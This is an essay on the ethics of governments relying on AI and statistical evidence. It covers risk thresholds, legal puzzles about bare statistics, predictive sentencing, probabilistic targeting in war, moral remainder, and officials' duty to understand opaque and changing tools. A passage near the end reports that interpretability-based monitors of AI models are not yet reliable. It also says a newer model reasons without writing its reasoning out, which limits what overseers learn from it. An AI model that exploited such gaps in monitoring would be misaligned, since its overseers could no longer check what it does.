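Elected officials have the best claim to decide how much harm the state may do to innocent people to catch guilty ones. The usual objection is that a legislature can't set a threshold for every tool, and that any it did set would be out of date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power set limits on risk, and found no good general guidance on how to define them. It concluded that the choice involves difficult value judgements about harms, benefits, the cost of precautions and uncertainty.

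A legislature could avoid much of this by setting the ratio of W to M for each kind of action, such as an arrest or the suspension of a benefit, without regulating the tools themselves. The ratio depends on what the state does to people, so it would stay the same when an agency bought new software. For each group of people it uses the tool on, the agency would then work out which score corresponds to the required probability and publish the result. Developers would have to supply calibrated probabilities and disclose how they had weighted errors in training. If a police force wanted a lower threshold because it was losing leads, it would have to ask for one publicly and show how many of those leads had been right.

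## Moral costs that good odds do not remove

Even if an agency meets a publicly agreed threshold in every case, some of the people it acts against may still have a fair complaint. A well-known puzzle about this comes from civil law, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

### The gatecrasher

*The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent. A civil court normally finds for the claimant if the claim is more likely to be true than false, so the organisers should apparently win the price of admission from him.

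Most people find this result unacceptable. The organisers could use the same evidence to win against everyone else in the seats. If admission were £10, they could sue all 1,000 people and collect £10,000, although the gatecrashers owe only £5,010 and the other 499 would pay twice.

A wider margin would not solve the whole problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) considers a stadium where only ten of 1,000 people bought tickets. If John is one of the crowd, the chance that he is a gatecrasher is 99 per cent. It still seems wrong to convict him on the head count alone, though a video recording that was right 99 per cent of the time would seem good enough. A benefits office that stops payments to everyone with a score above 90 per cent does something similar, so it needs to know what the head count lacks that the recording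 has.

### What the head count lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In one of her examples, a taxi weaves across the road at night and makes Mrs Smith crash. She cannot see its colour, but six in ten of the town's cabs belong to Red Cab. That 60 per cent figure has no causal connection with the crash. If a witness said the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why the witness thought so. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party might explain the crash. Thomson counts both the witness's report and the party as "individualized" evidence.

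Statistics can also be individualized evidence. If the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses may be less reliable than statistics, but she thinks individualized evidence provides a kind of guarantee, so that a court that gets the verdict right is not just lucky. Someone who knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery can be 95 per cent sure that he will lose, but does not know that he will, even if he does. Thomson sympathizes with those who think it unjust to punish anyone on evidence of that sort.

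Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, which they call sensitivity. Evidence passes if the court would not have accepted the claim had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, the head count would have been almost the same, so the court would still have convicted him. Camera footage in that case would probably not have shown him climbing the fence, so the court would have acquitted him.

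Both accounts have trouble with misleading evidence. Suppose an honest witness with good eyesight says the cab was red when it was green. Her testimony fails both tests, because the cab being red can't have caused her belief and she made the claim even though it was false. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann objects that on either account a court could never convict an innocent person without somebody being at fault. That is implausible, because careful courts sometimes hear convincing evidence that happens to be wrong.

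Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, add that a judge can't use a test whose result depends on whether the defendant is guilty. They prefer the philosopher Martin Smith's proposal to ask whether a mistake would call for an explanation. If a video shows John climbing the fence but he had bought a ticket, something unusual must have happened, such as tampering. If the only evidence against him is that 990 of the 1,000 people in the crowd had no ticket, and he turns out to be one of the ten who did, the mistake needs no explanation.

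Smith's test is easy to apply to AI outputs. If a tool matches a claimant to a wage record and she turns out to have no job, the office should look for an explanation, such as another person with the same name. But the mother in the moral encroachment example had an 85 per cent score based on details such as her postcode. If she turns out to be honest, no explanation is needed.

Evidence of the right kind can still be very weak. Thomson imagines a witness who sees that a killer has four unusual features, a combination found in only one man in ten million. Among a billion men, 100 would have all four, so on this evidence alone a defendant who has them is only 1 per cent likely to be the killer. A face match from a very large database has the same weakness, even though the offender's face caused the image. DNA evidence can be far stronger, and Schmidt and colleagues argue that DNA-comparison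 software can sometimes supply individualized evidence even though its result is a probability.

### The mistakes that come from refusing statistics

In the stadium, finding everyone liable would produce ten wrong verdicts, and finding nobody liable would produce 990. Enoch and colleagues take this cost so seriously that they deny that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. System A convicts people only on evidence that meets a standard such as sensitivity, while System B does not insist on this but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They would choose System B, and they regard a preference for System A as a fetish about knowledge, a charge they discuss again in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

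Enoch and colleagues offer a practical reason to distrust statistical evidence. Suppose John is outside a stadium and knows that 98 per cent of the people inside will have got in without paying. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. Camera footage would give him a reason, because it would show whether he paid. Similarly, a benefits score based on postcode and family size gives claimants no reason to be honest, because declaring their income does not lower it. However, Enoch and colleagues accept that their argument gives courts no reason to reject statistical evidence when it doesn't weaken incentives in this way.

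Refusing to rely on statistical evidence can also be unjust to victims. Ross (2021) argues this in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, using cases of negligence by drug companies and other industries. For example, some women developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, but many companies had sold it and the women often could not prove which one had made the pills. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. A company with 20 per cent of the market would pay about 20 per cent of the damages, which is roughly the share of the harm it had caused.

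Using the same method at the rodeo would mean charging everyone £5.01. The organisers would recover exactly what they were owed, but the 499 people who had already paid would have to pay half as much again. The DES ruling is easier to defend because every company that paid had sold the harmful drug, whereas those 499 spectators had done nothing wrong.

Smiciklas, of Northwestern University's law school, denies that American law has a general aversion to statistics and argues that even bare statistics can support a verdict if they are reliable. If so, the puzzle is a poor description of what courts do, though courts might still be wrong to rely on such statistics.

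The accuracy argument is strongest when no better evidence is available, as in the stadium. Government offices can usually get better evidence. A benefits office, for example, can ask for a payslip. If it relies on a score because asking takes time, it can't argue, as the stadium could, that the alternative was to let 990 gatecrashers go free.

### Whether a risk score is about this person

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualized sentence. In 2016 the state's supreme court conceded that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend", but upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about Loomis.

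Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, explains that such a score measures how often an outcome occurred among people in a database who resemble the defendant in certain recorded ways. The score uses details about Loomis, but the link between those details and reoffending comes from other people's behaviour. Better software could make the prediction more accurate without changing this.

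Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a severe sentence needs different evidence, such as a report from a close relative who has watched the offender become more involved in drugs and crime. But the relative also relies partly on a generalisation, that people in his situation usually reoffend, and she may predict less accurately than the software. Her advantage is that she would notice if he stopped taking drugs, whereas a score based on his age at first arrest would never change.

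Jorgensen also argues that before intentionally harming someone, officials need confidence that is both high and resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to push it below the threshold. A 92 per cent estimate from group data is often fragile, because one payslip may overturn it. This is a good reason to check before acting, even for someone who sees no special value in individualized evidence.

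On Jorgensen's account, the right to "be treated as an individual" is a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. It allows the use of a predictive factor in criminal law on three conditions:

- People can control the factor.
- They can find out that officials use it.
- Any extra burden they cannot avoid brings greater benefits to the same people who bear it.

A benefits office that had to meet the same conditions could not use a claimant's postcode, because a poor family can't easily move. It could use a record of missed reporting deadlines if it told claimants in advance. Agencies often want to keep such factors secret so that dishonest people can't manipulate them. Jorgensen replies that manipulation is a problem only if people can easily change the factor without changing the behaviour that matters. If claimants respond to the published rule by reporting on time, they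 are doing what the office wants.

Jorgensen suspects that few uses of prediction in criminal law would meet all three conditions. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, warns that risk tools turn an autonomous individual into "merely a predicted object". This objection seems overstated when group data prompts a phone call that only gives the claimant a chance to explain. It is much more convincing against a longer prison sentence, because the extra years depend partly on what other people did.

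### Killing on a probability

In war, acting on a probability can mean killing someone who has done nothing to lose the right to life. Seth Lazar asks in *In dubious battle* how deontologists, who believe that some acts can be wrong even when they have the best results, should deal with this risk. He rejects a threshold like the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt and argues that deontologists should instead build their principles into decision theory, which weighs an act's possible outcomes by their likelihood.

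One weakness of thresholds is that a commander who applies them to each strike separately never has to count the civilian deaths expected across all the strikes. Suppose a targeting system gives each of ten men a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, and the threshold for a strike is 90 per cent. The commander is then permitted to strike all ten. But on average one of the ten will be a civilian, and if the chances are independent, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten are fighters.

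In decision theory, a strike on a man who is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter counts as a tenth of an innocent death. A deontologist can give killing an innocent person much more weight than failing to save one. If killing is five times as bad, each strike has to save more than half a life on average. Given the same odds, a strike on a man who is about to bomb a market could easily meet that condition, but a strike on a man who may join a battle next year probably could not. The legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt would still apply to both men.

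This approach has difficulty with absolute prohibitions. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-million risk of doing so rules out a strike, and nobody could ever justifiably fire a weapon. If it is only finitely bad, a large enough benefit could justify killing someone who is almost certainly innocent. Deontologists who accept decision theory therefore have to give up some of the firmness that drew many of them to deontology.

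In *Risky Killing*, Lazar argues that how wrong a killing is depends partly on how likely it was that the victim was not liable to be killed. Suppose two commanders each kill a civilian, the first after careful checks that left a 2 per cent chance of a mistake and the second with a 40 per cent chance. On Lazar's view, the second commander did the greater wrong, though many people would say that the wrongs were equal and the second commander is only more to blame. If Lazar is right, a commander owes it to the person who might be killed to check the target, whether or not the check would save them.

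A commander who kills an innocent person may claim that the act was justified or that it was excusable. An act is justified if it was the right thing to do on the available evidence. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but gives a reason not to blame the person who did it. A commander might confirm a missile launcher with fresh images and two independent sources, then strike it to save a town, killing a civilian mechanic who was inside without any sign of his presence. That strike was probably justified. Another commander, awake for 30 hours, might misread a similarity score as a probability and bomb a family's house. That strike was not justified by the commander's exhaustion, though the exhaustion may be an excuse.

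The distinction affects what should happen next. Another commander with the same evidence about the launcher should make the same decision. Nobody should repeat the strike on the house, and the military has to change its working hours and the display that led to the misreading. When an agency defends a mistake by saying that the official followed procedure, it may mean that the decision was right or that the official is not to blame for a wrong one.

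Some philosophers would call the strike on the launcher a wrong with a very good excuse, not a fully justified act, because the mechanic never lost his right to life. But people on both sides can agree that his family is owed something.

### Dirty hands and moral remainder

Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) that a politician can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. In his best-known example, rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around a city, and the bombs will explode within 24 hours. A newly elected leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who knows, or probably knows, where the bombs are. The leader believes torture is wrong, both before and after giving the order. Walzer thinks a good politician would rightly feel guilty about this.

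The obvious objection is that this is contradictory, because a leader who gave the right order has nothing to feel guilty about. A utilitarian can add that a leader who chose correctly has done no wrong, but that guilt is still useful because it makes leaders slow to order torture.

Bernard Williams had already replied to this in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). When two obligations conflict, acting on the more important one does not cancel the other. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital has acted well but still owes the friend an explanation and perhaps amends. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder. In later work, Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Everyone regrets the death, but the driver has a particular reason to regret it because he caused it, and people would think badly of him if he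 shrugged it off.

Most officials who use AI resemble the driver more than Walzer's politician. A caseworker who follows a sound procedure and stops an honest family's payments has not knowingly done something forbidden. But the driver had no reason to expect to kill anyone, whereas an agency with a calibrated tool knows roughly how many people it will wrong. If it stops payments to 1,000 households that each have a 90 per cent chance of hidden income, about 100 of them will be honest.

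Although the agency can't identify those households in advance, it can prepare to compensate them. If each wrongful suspension causes £2,000 of losses, the agency should set aside about £200,000 and give households a quick way to claim it. It should also count that money as a cost when deciding whether the policy is worthwhile.

Regret can become an empty gesture. An agency that expresses deep regret every year but changes nothing has not made amends. Walzer admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who accept execution as the punishment for killing, but he recognised that politicians seldom face anything similar.

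### Paying the debt after deferring to a machine

Suppose a caseworker stops a family's payments on a tool's recommendation, without opening the file, and the family turns out to be honest. The agency can compensate them, which takes only money and a record of what happened. An apology is harder, because it requires somebody to accept the decision as their own. If the caseworker tells the family that the system flagged them, she has explained the mistake but not apologised for it. She can sincerely apologise for not reading the file, but that is a different wrong from stopping an honest family's payments.

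Heads of government can sometimes apologise for mistakes they did not make, because they are responsible for the institution. President Clinton apologised for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, although he had not made the database error that led to it, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and to the families of the dead. A state that defers to a machine can therefore still apologise to the people it harms and compensate them.

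But it may make officials less likely to notice the debt. A caseworker who does not think of the decision as hers has little reason to find out what happened to the family. Williams also argued that politicians who are reluctant to do unpleasant things when they are necessary are the most likely to refuse when they are not. If a tool lets officials stop payments without discomfort, the office may lose the protection that reluctance provides.

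Discomfort is a poor guide to setting a threshold. A social worker who once left a child in a dangerous home may remove too many children afterwards. An agency is better off setting the threshold from all its cases and making a particular person responsible for following up each serious error.

### The argument that a person must bear the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something goes wrong when officials leave high-stakes decisions to AI, even if every decision is correct. Her argument has roughly five steps:

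1. Judges, doctors and others in similar roles have duties to the particular people whose lives they affect.
2. Those people are entitled to recognition respect, which is the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent.
3. When a decision could change someone's life, this respect requires a moral agent to bear its weight, by endorsing it and appreciating what it means for that person.
4. An AI system can't bear that weight, and an official who merely reports its output doesn't.
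5. Leaving such a decision to AI therefore fails to respect the person, even if the output is right.

Few people would deny that a judge has duties to the defendant, but the third step is more controversial. It has some intuitive support, because a judge who passed a life sentence while thinking about lunch would insult the defendant even if the sentence was correct. However, officials often decide benefit claims from paper files, without meeting the claimants or thinking much about their lives. If respect always required more personal attention than this, much of ordinary government would fail to show it. An official can also show respect by taking care to get the answer right.

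Susienka defends the fourth step by arguing that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that human beings share. DeVita similarly argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* that moral understanding depends on social experience. The paper responds to a proposal to train AI on human moral judgements, such as who should receive a donated kidney, with known biases removed. Better technology would not answer Susienka's further argument that even a system that could bear the weight would lack the relationship that gives a judge or doctor duties to the person.

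She goes too far when she writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A patient who learns that 95 per cent of people with his test results recover has learned something important about his own prospects, and a doctor who refused to consider that figure would be treating him badly. But her argument doesn't need this claim, because a judge can take a probability seriously and still decide for herself.

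Susienka also thinks that deferring to AI harms the people who defer. Judges who apply a harsh law to one person after another keep having to ask whether the law is right. An automated court could apply the same law consistently for years without anyone having to see how it affects people. This is a serious concern about whole institutions, but a weaker reason to reject a tool in any single case.

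The main reply is that people affected by a decision are owed the most accurate decision available. A wrongly jailed man would take little comfort in knowing that the judge felt how serious the decision was. The choice between System A and System B supports this reply, since most parents would want the system less likely to jail their innocent child.

Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment in court might prefer it. She also sets aside split-second decisions, such as those of autonomous weapons. She argues that at least some high-stakes decisions should carry a right to a human decision, and that the public should debate which ones. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much accuracy to give up for that right.

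### When the tool is more accurate than the judge

Suppose a court must decide which of 1,000 defendants to jail before trial, and 200 of them would commit a violent crime if released. A judge deciding alone and an AI tool would each jail 300 people, but the tool would jail more of those 200. A judge who uses the tool, but hears each defendant and sometimes overrules its recommendation, would get slightly worse results than the tool alone. A real court could only estimate these figures, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

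| | Judge alone | Tool alone | Judge using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous defendants jailed | 120 | 160 | 155 |
| Harmless defendants jailed | 180 | 140 | 145 |
| Dangerous defendants released | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| Chance that a harmless defendant goes to jail | 22.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |

Ignoring the tool would be very hard to defend, because it would mean jailing 40 more harmless people and releasing 40 more who would commit a violent crime. It also wouldn't make the decisions more individual in any deep sense, because the judge's impressions also depend on how similar defendants have behaved in the past. Under Susienka's argument, the judge should take responsibility for the decision, but she can still use good evidence, including the tool.

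On accuracy alone, the tool should decide alone, because involving the judge raises a harmless defendant's chance of jail from 17.5 to 18.1 per cent. In return, every defendant gets a hearing before someone who can consider facts the tool lacks and who must answer for the decision. Many people could reasonably accept that exchange for themselves. They would have much less reason to accept it if the judge overruled the tool so often that the chance of jail rose to 22 per cent. The argument from respect can therefore justify only a small loss of accuracy.

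The judge must have real power to disagree, or she is only announcing the tool's decision. She also needs time, and 20-minute hearings for all 1,000 defendants would take about 333 hours. A court that did not have that much time might hear only the 300 people whom the tool would jail, which would take 100 hours. Everyone who stands to lose their liberty would then get a hearing, although future victims also have an interest in who is released.

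Under the combined option, 145 of the 300 people in jail would have harmed nobody, and the court will never know which ones, so it can't apologise to them individually. A conviction or acquittal would not identify them, because guilt of the original charge doesn't establish what someone would have done on release. The court can treat detention as a burden that these people bear for the safety of others. It could then give all 300 decent conditions and an early trial, and pay them for lost wages.

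## The duty to understand the tool

A judge who relies on a risk tool needs a better reason than a sincere belief that it works. The English mathematician William Clifford made the classic argument for this in his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877).

### Clifford's shipowner

A shipowner is about to send emigrants across the ocean. He knows that his ship is old and poorly built and often needs repairs, and others have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, puts his trust in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders, until he sincerely believes that the ship is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

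Clifford considers the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he would have formed his belief in the same way.

The head of a benefits agency may be in a similar position if she has heard doubts about a fraud tool but reassures herself that its first year went well. Like the ship's earlier voyages, a year with few complaints is some evidence, but only if the families the agency wronged would have known how to complain.

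Clifford agrees that the owner had a duty to have the ship inspected before it sailed, however certain he was that it was safe. But he argues that people who already hold a strong belief, or want to hold it, can't investigate as fairly as people in real doubt. For the same reason, an agency shouldn't let the manager who chose a tool run its evaluation.

Clifford went much further and concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James objected in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that someone who cares only about avoiding error will miss many truths. An agency makes that mistake if it refuses to use a well-tested tool for finding children in danger until every doubt is gone. But the duty of inquiry doesn't depend on Clifford's general rule. In the shipowner's case, it is enough that other people bore the risk, that he had reason to doubt the ship, and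 that an inspection would probably have revealed the danger.

Clifford also imagines a man who is too busy to study the evidence, and answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." A caseworker with 40 files to finish by Friday can't put off judgement for ever. But Clifford accepts that people sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities that don't justify belief, because they learn from the results. An agency can do this by trying a tool on a few hundred cases and checking every output before anyone acts on it.

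### Understanding why an output is true

The shipowner could have met his duty by hiring an inspector, without becoming a shipwright. On a more demanding view, people should grasp for themselves why a claim is true. Hila (2024) defends a version of this view in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, arguing that only internalist justification, which consists of reasons the believer has access to, produces knowledge. Reliabilist justification requires only that the belief came from a process that is usually right. In Hila's view, a language model can pass on information reliably, but people who accept its answers without understanding them will gradually become worse at their jobs and at their duties as citizens.

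Hila allows people to rely on a source without reasons of their own if they consistently evaluate how reliable it is. Hila applies these standards within a person's own area of competence. An asylum officer could then rely on translation software whose track record she had checked, but she would have to understand for herself why an applicant's account was credible.

An official can sometimes satisfy the demanding view without knowing anything about the tool. If a matching system links a claimant to a wage record, and the employer confirms by telephone that she has worked there since March, the caseworker knows why the match is correct. But a telephone call can't provide that understanding for a score based on postcode and family size, or for a forecast of next month's asylum claims. If officials could act only on outputs whose truth they understood, they would have to ignore most forecasts,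 including weather warnings that save lives. The demanding view therefore seems too strict as a general rule, but reasonable for a severe action against one person, where better evidence is usually available.

### Relying on a track record

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know all of this. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes lacking access to the steps of a process from having access but being unable to check them all.

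Large neural networks are hard to understand even when people are free to examine them. Reading a billion of a model's numerical settings, at one per second, would take almost 32 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what they did together. A much simpler formula can also be impossible to check if its owner keeps it secret, as the makers of COMPAS did. An agency can't do much about the limits of human understanding, but it can refuse to buy a tool whose maker won't let anyone examine it.

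Durán and Formanek deny that researchers must follow every step of a computer simulation before believing its results. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, it is enough to have good grounds for thinking that the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of such grounds, each of which has a counterpart for a benefits tool:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification would catch a program that reads annual income as monthly income. Validation would compare its scores with what investigators later found.
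- **Robustness analysis.** If a £1 change in rent moves a household's score from 40 to 90, something is wrong.
- **A history of successes and failures.** The agency could count how many suspensions it later had to reverse.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experienced investigators could judge whether the factors behind the scores make sense.

Expert knowledge gives less support to machine learning models than to many simulations. Engineers who simulate a bridge start from independently tested physics. A fraud model learns patterns from old files, and often nobody has a theory of why those patterns should continue. The case for relying on such a model therefore has to depend more on the other three sources.

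A track record also has to be long enough. A tool that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest households could seem almost perfect in a test on 300 of them, because it would flag none about 5 per cent of the time. If an agency then used it on 100,000 honest households, it would flag about 1,000.

Philosophers have long objected that a reliabilist must decide which process to measure, which they call the generality problem. For example, a face-matching system may give the right answer for 98 per cent of 900 clear photographs and 60 per cent of 100 grainy ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.2 per cent, but a detective with a grainy photograph should use the 60 per cent figure. The general rule is to use the narrowest group of similar cases that is still large enough to give a dependable rate.

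The official also has to know the tool's track record. Suppose two caseworkers use the same reliable tool, one because she has read the test results and the other because he likes its interface. The second would have trusted a bad tool just as much, and he couldn't give a wronged family any reason for having trusted this one. He resembles the shipowner whose ship arrived safely, even though a pure reliabilist could count both caseworkers as justified because the process is equally reliable.

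### Deferring to a tool as to an expert

People routinely act on the advice of doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't follow. In *AI and the expert* (2022), Amber Ross argues that this practice can serve as a model for relying on opaque AI. She draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. Ross sees transparency mainly as a way to establish that a tool is trustworthy, and thinks there may be other ways.

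She adapts Hardwig's account into three conditions for using an opaque tool in a serious matter: neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody could satisfactorily explain the opaque tool in the time available. The third condition is not met if a developer could explain the tool but won't spend the money. Even when all three conditions are met, the benefits must outweigh both the harm of possible failure and the harm of not doing the task at all.

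Ross accepts that many current uses would fail her first condition. A scoring tool with ten inputs may well fail the second too, because an agency could often replace it with a table of points any caseworker could add up. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in 2019 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her view is harder to defend for tools that summarise thousands of documents, since no transparent model does this nearly as well as a large language model. An agency that insisted on a transparent model for this task would have to give up the summaries or pay people to write them, who would also make mistakes.

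### Looking inside the model

Developers can't meet the most demanding standard either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that the makers of AI models mostly don't understand the mechanisms behind the models' abilities. Interpretability research tries to discover those mechanisms. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand them fully, but Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that a complete account has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

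Partial methods can still be useful. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey says such methods matter more now because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An official who reads the written reasoning may therefore learn less from it.

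In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of settings. Researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of a well-known image model. With ordinary design improvements and the same training data, at least 99 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to would not tell a caseworker whether a particular family has hidden income. It could help testers learn when the tool is likely to fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that better interpretability will help set limits on the range of possible errors.

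A convincing explanation may also be worthless. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard statistical methods found brain activity that seemed related to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many tiny regions without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that several popular methods for explaining AI can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. An agency could therefore ask a vendor to run its explanation feature on a copy of the model with randomized settings. If those explanations look as good as the ones for the real model, officials should ignore the feature's explanations.

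Even explanations that do reflect the model may not improve decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but no better at using them. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because they had more information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct.

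Explanations seem more useful for testing a tool than for deciding a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 people with some training in machine learning, ten trusted it after seeing its predictions, but only three did after seeing which parts of the pictures it had used. An agency might do better to give explanations to a few trained testers than to show one beside every score.

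### When the tool changes

An update to an AI tool can make what an official has learned about it false. Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) for cases where even an expert can't explain why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one on the same input.

The harm can occur even when the update is an improvement. Suppose a vendor updates a benefits office's fraud tool, which flags 800 employees and 200 self-employed people each month. Caseworkers had learned that the old version's flags were very reliable for employees and poor for the self-employed, so they thoroughly checked every self-employed case and none of the others.

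| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags among 800 employees | 16 (2%) | 40 (5%) |
| Wrong flags among 200 self-employed people | 80 (40%) | 20 (10%) |
| All wrong flags | 96 | 60 |
| Wrong flags that nobody checks | 16 | 40 |

The new version makes far fewer mistakes, but the office now wrongly stops payments to 40 households a month instead of 16. If the office requires flags to be 96 per cent accurate before it stops payments without a check, flags for employees used to meet that threshold, at 98 per cent, but no longer do, at 95. The caseworkers are using a rule they learned from experience, and nothing on the screen shows that it no longer holds.

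*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes three ways users can fail to learn about a change. The change may be unrecorded, recorded somewhere the user can't reach in time, or recorded in terms too technical for the user to understand. The paper rejects the two simplest remedies because telling users about every update would make the important changes easy to miss, and stopping updates would leave the tool out of date. It proposes measuring how much each update changes the qualities that matter for trusting the tool, and notifying users once the change passes a set threshold. Different users could have different thresholds, so a caseworker might hear only that flags for employees now need checking, while an auditor would get the full figures.

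Regulation covers only some of these changes. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system if an unforeseen change affects its compliance or alters its purpose. Many smaller changes don't require one, even though they affect how people should read the output. For medical software, US regulators let manufacturers specify in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will control them. A government agency could put similar terms in its contracts and add a right to test each new version on old cases before anyone uses it.

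The same product can also behave differently in two places at once, because local data and update schedules differ. An official who hears that a tool worked well in the next county should ask whether that county used the same version on the same kind of records.

### What an official can know

Officials who can't understand a tool's inner workings can still learn its purpose, the age and source of its data, its error rates on the people it will affect, what it cannot detect, and what changed in the last update. Each of these facts can change a decision, and understanding them doesn't require a degree in computer science.

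The age of the data is often the easiest thing to check. If employers' wage records reach a benefits office three months late, a man who lost his job in January may still appear to be earning in March. A caseworker who knows about the delay will ask him for his dismissal letter before deciding that he lied.

A tool's blind spots are harder to discover because its output doesn't show them. A fraud model that learned from past investigations may miss any kind of fraud that investigators never looked for. Its test results could still be excellent, since the test cases would come from the same investigations. The unflagged cases an agency needs to check calibration can also reveal this gap, if the agency picks them at random.

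What officials need to know about an AI tool depends on their role. A caseworker has to interpret one output, a manager has to decide how the office uses the tool, and a minister has to decide whether the state should use it at all.

| | Analyst or caseworker | Manager | Minister or commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which question the output answers | Whether staff use the tool for anything nobody has tested | What the state does to people because of it |
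| Data | The date and source of the record behind this output | How often the records change, and who corrects them | Whether the budget covers keeping them accurate |
| Error rates | How often outputs like this one are wrong for people like this | Rates for each group, measured on the agency's own cases | How many people the agency will wrong each year, and how many it would fail without the tool |
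| Blind spots | What to look for because the tool cannot | Which other checks cover the gap | The worst failure that could go unnoticed |
| Last update | Whether to read the output differently now | Test results before and after the change | Who has the power to reverse it |

This division of labour fails if each person assumes somebody else has done the checking. A minister needn't read the test report, but should know who has, and should have asked that person what would justify switching the tool off. A manager who can't get error rates for self-employed claimants must tell the caseworkers, who may otherwise assume that the published average applies to everyone.

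Understanding the tool takes modest effort. If a one-page summary takes 20 minutes to read, 500 caseworkers will spend about 167 hours on it in total. Measuring the error rates takes far more work, but the agency has to do that only once for each version of the tool. In an emergency, an official may have to act without some of this information, and a small or reversible step is then safer.

### Econometrics and forensic science

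Officials already rely on methods they don't understand. A finance minister may set taxes using a statistical model of the economy, and a prosecutor may rely on a DNA test, without being able to explain how either works. If nobody expects them to master those methods, demanding more of officials who use AI looks like a double standard.

Clifford himself accepted that people may believe a chemist about a reaction they can't test, if they have grounds to think the chemist is honest, is in a position to know and judges carefully. Part of the chemist's authority comes from other chemists who question and check the work. This suggests comparing the institutions that check each method instead of asking how well officials understand it.

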